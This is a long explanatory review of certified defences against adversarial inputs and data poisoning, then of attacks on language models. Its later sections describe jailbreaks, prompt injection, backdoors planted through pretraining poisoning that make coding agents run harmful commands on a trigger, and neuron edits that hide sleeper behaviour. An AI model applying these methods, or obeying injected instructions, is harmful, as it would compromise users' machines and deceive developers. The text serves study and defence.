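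The 2024 proofs cover labels close to linear functions, polynomials, and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the supplied model, and the user does not need to see its parameters. But they require the true labels to have one of these structures, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule relating a photograph's pixels to the object it shows, so the proofs do not yet offer a way to clean an image classifier.

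## Guarantees against altered inputs and corrupted data

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a limited budget can change a prediction, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers can compute certificates for photographs because, unlike the 2024 correction method of Goldwasser and colleagues, certificates don't require true labels that follow a simple mathematical rule.

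### What a certificate covers

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "stop", and a certificate shows that no ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 can alter the label. The label may still be wrong, so Sosnin and colleagues distinguish certified stable predictions, which the attacker cannot change, from certified correct predictions, which are also right. Certified accuracy counts only the certified correct predictions.

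The certificate does not cover a change of 0.6 or a rotated photograph. Each photograph also needs its own certificate. Poisoned training data can make certificates too small to be useful.

A method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it also finds every guarantee that holds. Complete methods have to solve the worst-case problem exactly, which is NP-hard. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Most methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to certify a prediction that no attacker could change.

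### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that adds noise to the input many times and takes a vote:

g(x) = the label c with the largest Pr[f(x + noise) = c]

The noise added to each value of the image comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the top label to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies and gives every other label to at most a share p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

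R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "stop", the radius is about 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker who adds δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. The worst possible f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and the top label's share then falls to

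Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ turns a point on the curve back into a share. In the example, a change of 0.5 can reduce the share from 90% to 61% at worst, and a change of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because a classifier with that flat boundary would change its answer just beyond R.

The true vote shares of a deep network are unknown, so the certification program estimates them:

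1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many get that label.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, it reports the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "stop", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks slightly, to 0.63. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With this many copies, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ.

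The amount of noise determines how much clean accuracy the classifier gives up. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet photographs, since an ordinary network would never have seen such images, and reported these results:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

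They also list 19% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5. The largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at this noise level is 1.9, so the σ in that row is probably a misprint.

Gaussian noise gives guarantees for ℓ2 distance, which are weak when converted to other distances. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of about 2.9/255, well below the usual budget of 8/255. An attacker can also make the system abstain without changing the true winner of the vote, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the vote too close to a tie.

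### Certified accuracy in 2026

Newer methods certify more images, but certified accuracy still falls quickly as the radius grows. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, with a clean accuracy of 85.4%. On ImageNet it reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, with a clean accuracy of 72.3%. These results exceed those of the compared methods by at least 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 and at least 2.1 points on ImageNet.

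Some of its other figures cannot come from the standard formula alone. With σ = 0.25, it reports certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0, which is eight times σ. Certifying that radius by ordinary sampling would take more than a million billion noisy copies of each image.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies a classifier without adding noise to the image. The method passes each image through a pretrained network and models each class as an ellipsoidal cloud in that network's internal space. The classifier picks the class whose cloud best fits the image. A formula gives the certified radius, based on how much better the best cloud fits than the next one and how fast the pretrained network's output can change near the image. Real classes do not form perfect ellipsoids, but the paper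 proves that certified accuracy declines gradually as the fit gets worse.

### Bound propagation and certified training

Interval bound propagation needs no sampling. It replaces each number in the network with the range of values it could take under any change the attacker is allowed to make. For example, if a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes 2a − 3b can produce anything from −0.1 to 0.9. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.9. The method continues like this to the last layer, and certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score for the chosen label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

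Interval propagation is sound, but its ranges are wider than necessary because it treats the values in the network as independent. If two units always produce the same value, somewhere between 0 and 0.9, their difference is always zero, but interval propagation gives it a range of −0.9 to 0.9. Such errors accumulate over many layers, and for an ordinary deep network the final ranges are usually too wide to certify anything.

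Certified training makes networks easier to certify by using these ranges in the training loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain how it relates to adversarial training:

loss under a real attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from the ranges

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side and often produces networks that resist attack well but are hard to certify. Certified training lowers the right-hand side, which limits the worst case but usually reduces clean accuracy more, as with the easily certified RobustBench network described earlier.

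Networks trained with tighter bounds have consistently done worse than networks trained with simple intervals, even though tighter bounds give more precise ranges. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the training loss less smooth and so harder to minimise.

The best current methods train on a weighted mixture of the two losses. The mixture is not a true upper bound, so a separate program has to certify the finished network. In the version by Melis and colleagues, the network also learns to give attacked images the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the unaltered ones. In matched tests, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over a method that copied the teacher's internal features.

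### Partition aggregation

Voting can also protect against corrupted training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the label that gets the most votes. Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content. For images, the assignment is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k. Inserting or removing one image therefore cannot move any other image to a different part.

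One inserted example reaches only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, so the winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one. The gap between them shrinks by two. If the top two labels have n₁ and n₂ votes, the prediction survives any

⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

insertions or removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. The number can be one lower if the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up.

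Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, with 33 votes for "stop", 14 for "speed limit" and 3 for other labels. The gap is 19 votes, so the prediction survives any 9 insertions or removals of training examples. After 9 worst-case changes, "stop" still leads by 24 votes to 23, but a tenth could put it behind by 23 to 24. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may insert the new version into another. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to survive only 4 altered examples.

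The proof holds for any corrupted examples and any kind of model, as long as each model is completely determined by its part of the data. To meet this condition, Levine and Feizi sorted the images before training and fixed the random numbers. The theorem applies to any starting dataset, including a poisoned one, so someone with possibly poisoned models can count their votes and learn at least how many examples must have been corrupted for training on clean data to have given a different answer.

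Splitting the data leaves each model with fewer examples. On CIFAR-10, each of 50 models trained on about 1,000 images and was right 56.39% of the time. Voting together, they reached 70.16% accuracy, and at least half of the test images were certified correct against nine insertions or removals of training images. More models allow larger vote gaps only if the models still agree. With 250 models, clean accuracy fell to 55.65%, and at least half of the test images were certified correct against only five insertions or removals.

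Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the standard poisoning benchmark lets the attacker alter 500. These guarantees are far too small to cover most published attacks, though the method may still stop some of them in practice. The method did better on handwritten digits, which are simpler data. With 3,000 models, it had a clean accuracy of 93.36%, and half of the test images were certified correct against 509 changes to a training set of 60,000.

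It also does better against an attacker who can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every model can learn from all of them while using only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

All these figures are conservative in that they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of corrupted examples for each test image, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

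*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by using each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is right, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

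### Limiting the influence of any one change

Randomized smoothing and partition aggregation both limit how much one change can affect the vote, then check whether the winner's lead is large enough to withstand that effect. Smoothing uses noise to limit how much a small shift of the image can change the vote shares, while partition aggregation ensures that an inserted example can change only one vote. Levine and Feizi adapted partition aggregation from a defence against evasion that classifies many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels hidden, so that a few altered pixels can affect only a few copies.

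Differential privacy uses the same idea to protect personal data. In its simplest form, it requires that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most some factor c. Suppose a randomised training method meets this requirement and gives a photograph the label "stop" with probability 0.7 and "speed limit" with probability 0.2. One replaced example can at worst divide the first probability by c and multiply the second by c, and k replacements can do so k times. "Stop" stays ahead as long as

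0.7/0.2 > c^(2k)

With c = 1.1, this holds for up to six replacements.

The same argument applies to inputs if pixels take the place of records. PixelDP used this argument from privacy theory to give the first guarantee for randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues later replaced the privacy argument with a direct one and obtained a larger radius.

Certificates can also help with privacy. A private system normally adds enough noise to its answers to cover the worst case. When Sosnin and colleagues could certify that a prediction would stay the same if several examples were replaced, they could add less noise to that answer. In their tests, this kept accuracy close to its noise-free level under privacy requirements up to ten times stricter than the usual method could handle.

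### Following corrupted data through training

Partition aggregation requires a special way of training. Abstract Gradient Training, the method of Sosnin and colleagues, instead calculates what corrupted data could do to a largely ordinary training run. It applies interval propagation to the parameters:

1. Every parameter starts at a known value.
2. For each batch of data, the program calculates a range for the gradient that covers every allowed corruption and every value the parameters could have by then.
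3. It uses this range to update the lowest and highest possible value of each parameter.
4. After training, it certifies a prediction if every model within the final ranges gives the same label.

An attacker who can replace training examples with arbitrary data could produce an enormous gradient. The method therefore clips each entry of an example's gradient to between −κ and κ, much as private training methods do. In a batch of 10,000 examples with κ = 0.1, an attacker who replaces 100 examples contributes at most 0.001 to any entry of the average gradient.

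The certificates hold only for a fixed starting point, data order and training settings. The ranges also widen at every step, partly because the calculation allows for a different set of corrupted examples for each parameter. Useful guarantees often require large batches or short training runs, and they are weaker for tasks with many classes. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 images, 3,000 of them showing a condition missing from the network's original training data. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 of those 3,000 images could have wrong labels.

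*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removed the looseness by writing the corruption, the training and the test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives both the strongest possible attack and an exact certificate. The paper describes the method as the first for poisoning that is both sound and complete, but tests it only on linear models. With 100 training examples and a one-hour limit, the method found exact answers for up to five changed labels. It still gave valid bounds when more labels were changed, while earlier interval methods certified nothing on such small datasets.

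Exact robustness to poisoning is likely to be hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-complete to find the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the new labels and gives a chosen test input the attacker's label. This means that nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Partition aggregation avoids the difficulty because its design makes the effect of each example easy to count.

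Gupta and colleagues calculated lower and upper bounds on the number of training labels that must be changed to alter a prediction. For one handwritten 0, changing two of 1,404 labels was enough for a linear classifier to read it as a 4, though ordinary training might not find that classifier. When they retrained with the label changes they had found for that dataset, the model gave the intended wrong answer only 17% of the time on average. The lower bounds were often zero, but on a census dataset of about 80,000 examples, they showed that 5% of the test inputs would each need more than 500 changed labels.

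### What certificates cost

| Method | What the attacker may change | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | One input, within an ℓ2 distance | 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, 110 seconds for an ImageNet image |
| Interval bound propagation | One input, usually within an ℓ∞ distance | About two ordinary passes through the network for each input, after special training |
| Partition aggregation | A number of training examples | About 75 minutes to train 50 small CIFAR-10 models, all of which must then classify every input |
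| Abstract Gradient Training | A number of training examples, with or without a limit on each change | Typically less than twice the time of ordinary training |
| Exact optimisation | The same, for small linear models | Up to an hour for a few changed labels among 100 examples |

The teams used different hardware, so only large differences in their timings are meaningful. At 15 seconds each, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours. A service could still use smoothing without certifying every answer. Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying images nearly ten times faster. Its method treats the network as linear near each image and calculates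 the effect of the noise instead of sampling it.

For training data, the method that needs less computation gives weaker guarantees. Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with partition aggregation on handwritten digits with changed labels. Theirs took a few seconds, and they estimated that partition aggregation with 3,000 models would take about 20 hours. The training times published by Levine and Feizi imply 8 to 14 hours, and the models can train in parallel. Partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every setting tested.

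### Certificates for both stages

A certificate against poisoning does not protect against evasion. In the example with 33 votes to 14, corrupting any nine training images cannot change the answer for that photograph. But an attacker who alters the photograph itself might change dozens of votes at once, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

Partition aggregation gives some protection against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the vote count applies to an image with a trigger just as it does to any other. If the gap in votes between the top two labels is large enough, the ensemble gives the triggered image the same label it would have given after clean training. This helps only if the trigger would not fool cleanly trained models.

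A joint certificate removes that condition by covering changes to both the training data and the test input. Abstract Gradient Training, by Sosnin and colleagues, can provide one. It first calculates the range of values each parameter could take, then passes a range of inputs through the network while letting the parameters vary within those ranges. An earlier system, FullCert, also covered both stages, but Sosnin and colleagues say it handled only attacks in which every training example may change by a limited amount. Their method also handles an attacker who changes a small number of examples by any amount.

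The guarantees are small so far. In the test on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues gave the attacker the same budget for each altered training image and for the test image. Even with no poisoned examples, a budget of 0.009 per input value reduced certified accuracy to below 50%, and larger budgets reduced it further. Much of the weakness therefore came from the test-time attack, even though the network had been pretrained to resist small changes to its inputs.

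## Language models and other generative models

The certificates in the previous section all assume a budget, such as an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 or nine changed training images. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no obvious budget for their inputs. They predict how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Users can type anything, and the answer may be a poem, a medical explanation or a command for a computer to run. Researchers therefore lack a correct label for each input and a small distance within which that label stays the same, both of which made image classifiers convenient to study.

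### Attacks without a label or a distance

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, compare the old problems with the new ones. An attacker on an image classifier has to

find a change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

while an attacker who wants a language model to produce something harmful has to

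find any prompt p such that harm(model(p)) = 1

The second problem has no ε because there is no original input to stay close to. Image researchers needed a limit because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog is not an attack, whereas a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was. But nobody has a mathematical definition of harm, and not every prompt that leads to harmful text is interesting. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage they have just typed learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues note that there is no common standard for which prompts should count.

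Searching for the worst prompt is also difficult, because a word cannot be moved slightly towards another word, whereas pixel values can be changed in small steps and the gradient gives the direction. A CIFAR-10 photograph is therefore far easier to attack, even though it has 10^3,780 allowed versions and a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 has only 10^100. Rando and colleagues report that people find stronger attacks on language models than optimisation programs do. The comparison they cite dates from 2024, though, and AI agents have since written working attacks on some defended image classifiers, so human attackers may not stay ahead.

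Some threat models let the attacker change the model as well as its input. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can train it further. Someone who does this to get dangerous information from a language model may not care if its other abilities get worse, whereas someone attacking an image classifier this way would only be spoiling their own copy. A defence against this attack must withstand changes to the parameters, which often outnumber the input values by about a thousand to one.

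### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, to make the model take an unauthorised action or reveal private information. Both are test-time attacks because they leave the model's parameters unchanged, and they belong to the deployment stage in NIST's taxonomy.

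The user of a chatbot is usually the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email has to read messages from strangers, one of whom may be an attacker. The risk is greatest for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a browser or a command line.

An advantage of studying prompt injection is that researchers can check directly whether an attack succeeded, for example by seeing whether the assistant sent a private file. This requires a realistic environment with working tools, and each new task takes effort to build. Many studies instead simulate the tools and use another language model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

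Developers defend language models by training them on attacks that have already worked, perturbing their internal activations during training, screening inputs and outputs with a separate classifier, or randomly altering the input. None of these methods has a guarantee like that of randomized smoothing. Adaptive testing has shown that some published defences are less robust than first reported.

### Scoring open-ended answers

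A program can check an image classifier's answer against a label. To score thousands of free-form answers, researchers usually ask a second language model, called a judge, whether each one is harmful. If a share s of the answers really is harmful, the judge catches a share t of those, and it wrongly flags a share u of the harmless ones, then

measured success rate = s·t + (1 − s)·u

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured success rate is 5.9%. If a new defence cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to 5.1%, because most of the answers the judge flags are harmless. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges have counted any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, which makes the rate of wrongly flagged answers large.

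An automated judge's errors can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge recognises 80 of them. If a developer filters the model's output with something similar to the judge, the filter will block those 80, and the judge will then find no harmful answers, although 20 remain. Judges can also be attacked. Human judges are slow and not always better, since someone without expert knowledge may be unable to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

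Clean accuracy has no simple counterpart either. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so an evaluation also has to measure how helpful the model remains, over a range of tasks that nobody can list in full. Tests are also harder to repeat, because companies keep many leading models on their own servers, often behind filters, and update them without notice. If an attack that worked in March fails in May, an outsider cannot tell whether the model became more robust or the company blocked that one prompt.

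### How many documents a poisoner needs

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, to teach the model to predict the next token. Post-training then uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data to turn the model into an assistant. This data typically includes example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), comparisons between better and worse answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. An attacker could poison the data at any stage, but a later stage may overwrite what the model learned earlier.

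The estimate by Graf and colleagues for comments in Common Crawl suggests that the web is the most exposed source. Researchers had usually assumed that a poisoner controls a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to poison more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their proportion. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at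 random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in its input. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ given the earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The backdoor works if perplexity rises sharply when the trigger is present and the model otherwise writes normally. In one study, a rise of 50 was the threshold for noticeable damage.

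Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack required 0.1% of the largest training set, an attacker would have to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

One plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned examples.

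Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They gave a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples used in training again predicted success much better than their share of the data. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned two existing assistant models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For one of these models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, and even with a similar but incorrect one, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

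The figure of 250 comes from one fairly simple behaviour and is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Above that level, the outcome sometimes depended on the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, and adding clean data did not protect against a fixed number of them. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data that has little effect by itself can produce a hidden backdoor once contrasting clean examples are mixed in.

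Given these results, a developer should state a poisoning budget for language models as an absolute amount rather than a percentage of the corpus. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a budget of "less than 0.001%" allows up to 2.6 million poisoned tokens, about six times what Souly and colleagues used.

### Does a backdoor survive later training?

Souly and colleagues did not settle whether backdoors survive later training. When they continued to pretrain the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them. They also did not test their gibberish models with realistic post-training. They considered earlier evidence inconclusive. One study had found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training, but its larger models were trained on less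 text than is normal for their size. Another, by Anthropic, had found that backdoors lasted better in large models, but its researchers had not planted them during pretraining. Microsoft cites the Anthropic study for its finding that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to the finished agent. Their attacker wants the agent to run a harmful command whenever a trigger appears. The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text, up to 0.1% of it, and knows nothing about the model's design, its later training or the software around it. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

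The experiments used two types of trigger. The first was a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The second was a kind of ordinary text that appears in the victim's own request, so the attacker, unlike most backdoor attackers, does not have to do anything once the agent is in use.

| Model size | Success after all training, ordinary text as trigger | Success after all training, rare string as trigger |
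|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The clean post-training barely weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The success rate had been low before post-training because the model had not yet learned the format of requests to an assistant. A developer who tested for the backdoor straight after pretraining could therefore have missed it.

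The success rates are high partly because of how Hu and colleagues counted. They ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted a success if it produced the harmful command at least once. If each run has a chance p of producing it, the score is

1 − (1 − p)^32

so a p of about 8% on every request would be enough for a score of 93%. This is a fair measure of the danger, since a popular agent would meet the trigger many times, but it does not mean that the agent obeyed the trigger nine times out of ten.

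The controls are convincing. Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without the trigger, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of runs on comparable requests without the trigger. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

The result's implications for leading models are less clear. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the experiments with 250 documents. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. However, Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of the lower rates. They found that success rose with model size and warn that further scaling may make the problem worse, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4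 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. Developers of leading models also use far more post-training, but the experiment shows that clean post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor.

### Borrowed datasets and models

Many companies build products by downloading a pretrained model and fine-tuning it on datasets that other people have published. A dishonest supplier anywhere in this supply chain could tamper with a model or dataset without having to deceive the developer of the original model.

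Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. A backdoor in a chatbot usually produces bad text at worst, but a coding agent has permission to change files and run programs, so the same kind of flaw lets an attacker break into the computer.

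A supplier may be able to give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour without training the model. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons (its internal units) could be enough. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could detect the threat by spotting unusual parameter edits. The practical advice, in the words of TechRadar's headline, is that "Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code".

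Buyers can also scan a model before they use it. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February on a Microsoft scanner that looks for three signs of poisoning in a language model. According to AI News, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that had learned to write insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The backdoors in the test were built for research, and the TrojAI programme found that detectors can become too specialised to the models used to develop them.

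Checking the data also has limits. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a screening monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Hashes, which can detect altered web images, help here only if the publisher is honest.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people openly poison data to protect their work or to damage AI systems. Nightshade, a free program from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an artist's pictures that are meant to mislead any image generator trained on them. It resembles the unlearnable examples described earlier, but it is meant to harm the model rather than just make the pictures worthless to a company that takes them.

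Nightshade's designers reported that it worked in controlled experiments on image generators trained on known quantities of altered pictures. These experiments do not show that artists' uploads have damaged a commercial product. Outsiders could hardly establish this, because companies rarely publish their training data and nobody can compare the finished generator with one trained on clean pictures. Companies can also wait for methods that overcome the alterations, a weakness that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found in tools that protect photographs of faces.

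Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has a broader target. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as a call for website owners to feed corrupted data to the programs that collect text for AI companies. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it wants to "inflict damage" on it. A source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies and that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

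Despite the headline, the article contains no evidence that the project has harmed any model. Landymore leaves open how many websites will take part and whether companies will easily filter the data out. The result with 250 documents does not clearly support the activists' approach, because it concerns a backdoor, which a model can learn from a few consistent examples when hardly anything in the clean text contradicts them. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, which is called availability poisoning, and its faulty code has to compete with a great deal of correct code on the same subjects. The web was full of buggy code before the project started, so developers already had reason to filter it. In experiments on images, availability poisoning lost most of its effect when even a tenth of the data was clean. It is unknown whether large language models behave the same way, but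 the activists have given no reason to expect otherwise.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues think that research on language models may repeat the history of research on image classifiers, but with harder problems. Defending classifiers against small changes to images is still an unsolved problem after a decade, and many evaluations were unreliable even though the correct label, the allowed size of the change and the measure of success were all well defined. Their paper covers six areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, and poisoning and backdoors. Poisoning has every difficulty they list. The harmful behaviour is hard to specify, poisoned data can enter at several stages, and a proper experiment compares a poisoned model with a clean one, which could cost millions of dollars for a leading model.

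They also discuss four opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally taken on real attackers. On this view, the small-distance threat model was always a simplification, and researchers could invent similar toy problems for text but have chosen not to. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of subject and fits the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that no real attacker was confined to tiny changes, but it does not help anyone measure whether a defence works.

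Another view holds that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images robustly. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for images of guacamole and never for images of cats, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Some researchers have therefore looked for directions in a model's internal activity that indicate a forbidden answer, so that they can block it. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including pieces that are harmless individually. They add that similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks, and that such methods have failed to block unwanted behaviour reliably in language models.

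Some companies try to make failures rare by using several layers of protection and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they object that it also stops outsiders from testing the system thoroughly, and that secrecy has hidden serious flaws in other kinds of software. The trade-off resembles the earlier disagreement about whether defences that stop only weak attackers are worth having.

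The most direct challenge is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Developers have some evidence for this. Zaremba and colleagues, for example, found that longer reasoning made many text attacks less likely to succeed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes more recent work, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, in which AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve its scores on public safety tests without reducing its general ability.

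The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the best agents on the same tests. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once a benchmark measures it, and the checks on new tests make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to score well on the old ones. It is weaker evidence that the agents would resist a determined attacker, because a benchmark's prompts do not change in response to a new defence. In research on image classifiers, fixed attacks repeatedly made weak defences look strong.

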